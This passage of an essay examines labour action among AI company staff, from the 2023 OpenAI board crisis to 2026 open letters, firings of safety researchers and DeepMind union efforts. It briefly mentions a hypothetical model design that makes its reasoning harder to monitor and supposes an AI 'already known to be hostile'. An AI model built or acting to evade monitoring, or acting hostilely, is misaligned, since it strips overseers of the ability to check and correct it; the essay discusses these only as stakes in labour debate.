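The day after that announcement, Sofia Liguori, a researcher at Google DeepMind in London, used sick leave and vacation days to stop work on her own. She resigned in October. Liguori had learned about Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government only when the company fired employees who protested against it in 2024, so the firings informed a possible recruit as well as frightening others. According to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, she concluded that petitions were not enough and said, "We should have gone on strike this year."

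### Seven hundred signatures in a weekend

OpenAI's staff came much closer to a mass walkout. On Friday, November 17, 2023, the company's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday morning more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the board resign, and by that evening over 700 had. The signers said they might leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary and would do so "imminently" if the board stayed. Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Altman was back by Wednesday, and most of the old board was gone.

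A job offer that covers everyone affects a worker's decision to leave more than one that covers a few. An engineer who left OpenAI would have had work whether they left alone or with 700 others. The free-rider problem was also unusually mild, because most employees were defending their own income. Many expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and that deal was in doubt without Altman.

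The letter left its signers free to stay, and it did not make their threat to leave conditional on a minimum number of others joining. Business Insider reported the following month that many employees had not really wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. By Monday evening, a missing name would have stood out. The episode shows that employees of one company can agree on a threat within three days if they all have somewhere to go, but this threat succeeded before anyone had to carry it out.

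### Speaking out in 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on July 28, 2026, drew signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies, a wider range than the earlier letters about military work. It had 1,134 signers on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,386, which Jasmine Wang, a signer at OpenAI, guessed was 8 to 10 percent of all staff at the leading AI companies. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They argued that competition kept any single company or country from slowing down alone, which is the problem that conditional pledges address.

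But the letter committed no one to stop work on any condition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two co-founders of OpenAI signed it, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. It was hardly a threat against their own companies. The newsletter thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the wording for making the strongest request possible without losing signers. People could agree to prepare for a slowdown without agreeing that one was needed yet. A promise to strike would presumably have attracted far fewer signers.

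Six weeks later Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Safety researchers had also quit Anthropic and OpenAI with public warnings in February, but this time people who still worked at the companies agreed in public. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade above 10 percent, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind posted warnings. "Jacob took the group chat public," an Anthropic employee told colleagues, according to the Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

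This looks like the end of preference falsification, in which people hide their real views. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, said people had kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. Within four days of Coxon's post, Amodei had published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Altman had agreed. The executives had other reasons too, including a summer of security incidents and growing political pressure. The statements spread quickly, but hardly anyone followed Coxon in resigning. Speaking up had become easy once others had done it, but resigning meant giving up about as much as before.

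The risk of speaking out may then have risen again. On October 1 OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Balesni said he believed they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. thezvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that no current OpenAI staff had commented.

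The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that during the investigation OpenAI's security team had asked the three to unlock their personal phones and show their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Encryption does not keep a pledge private if an employer can ask to see the phone, so staff who wanted to pledge a strike would do better to leave their names with an outside lawyer.

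### Plans to strike

AI company staff may already have considerable influence without striking. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers whom companies badly needed to keep, some with pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars, pushing OpenAI toward supporting regulation. When someone is that hard to replace, an implicit threat to leave is enough, which helps explain why few have needed to make an explicit one.

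Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes a conditional strike across two companies. Suppose OpenAI's managers want a model design that makes its reasoning harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build it first if OpenAI doesn't. OpenAI's organized staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike if Anthropic built it. If they said yes, both groups could refuse without giving the other company an advantage. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build it, as the essay concedes, which would recreate the free-rider problem among companies instead of workers.

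American law protects employees who act together over working conditions, but it does not protect a strike over a danger to everyone. The essay argues that this lack of protection matters little for people who are nearly irreplaceable. After OpenAI's firings, a few researchers might reasonably doubt that they are so hard to replace.

DeepMind staff in Britain have gone further, voting to unionize in May 2026. On November 12, two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a formal ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) put the number of eligible staff at about 1,000, while Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) put it at 1,200. Steinhorn also reported that organizers want a right to refuse particular projects on ethical grounds. The company's lawyers reply that staff can bargain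 only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not afford strikes, but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike."

Security guards were the largest group around these companies to authorize a strike in 2026. About 14,000 guards, who work for contractors at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, authorized one in September over unfair labor practices, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). Unlike the researchers, they had a union with members, a voting procedure and an ordinary grievance against an employer.

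People who publicly put the chance of human extinction at one in ten kept coming to work at AI companies, though many could live on their savings. Olson would point out that one resignation hardly changes the risk, and many safety researchers also believe that they lower it by staying. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who helped announce the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, urged those who remained to think about how to use their leverage. Someone employed by an AI already known to be hostile would have much less reason to think that staying helps, unless they meant to work badly on purpose.

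AI researchers' leverage may not last. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI could begin to make them obsolete as early as 2027, and DeepMind's organizers gave Steinhorn the same reason for forming a union now. Miners and electricians would probably keep their leverage for longer, but they have less money to live on while they refuse to work.
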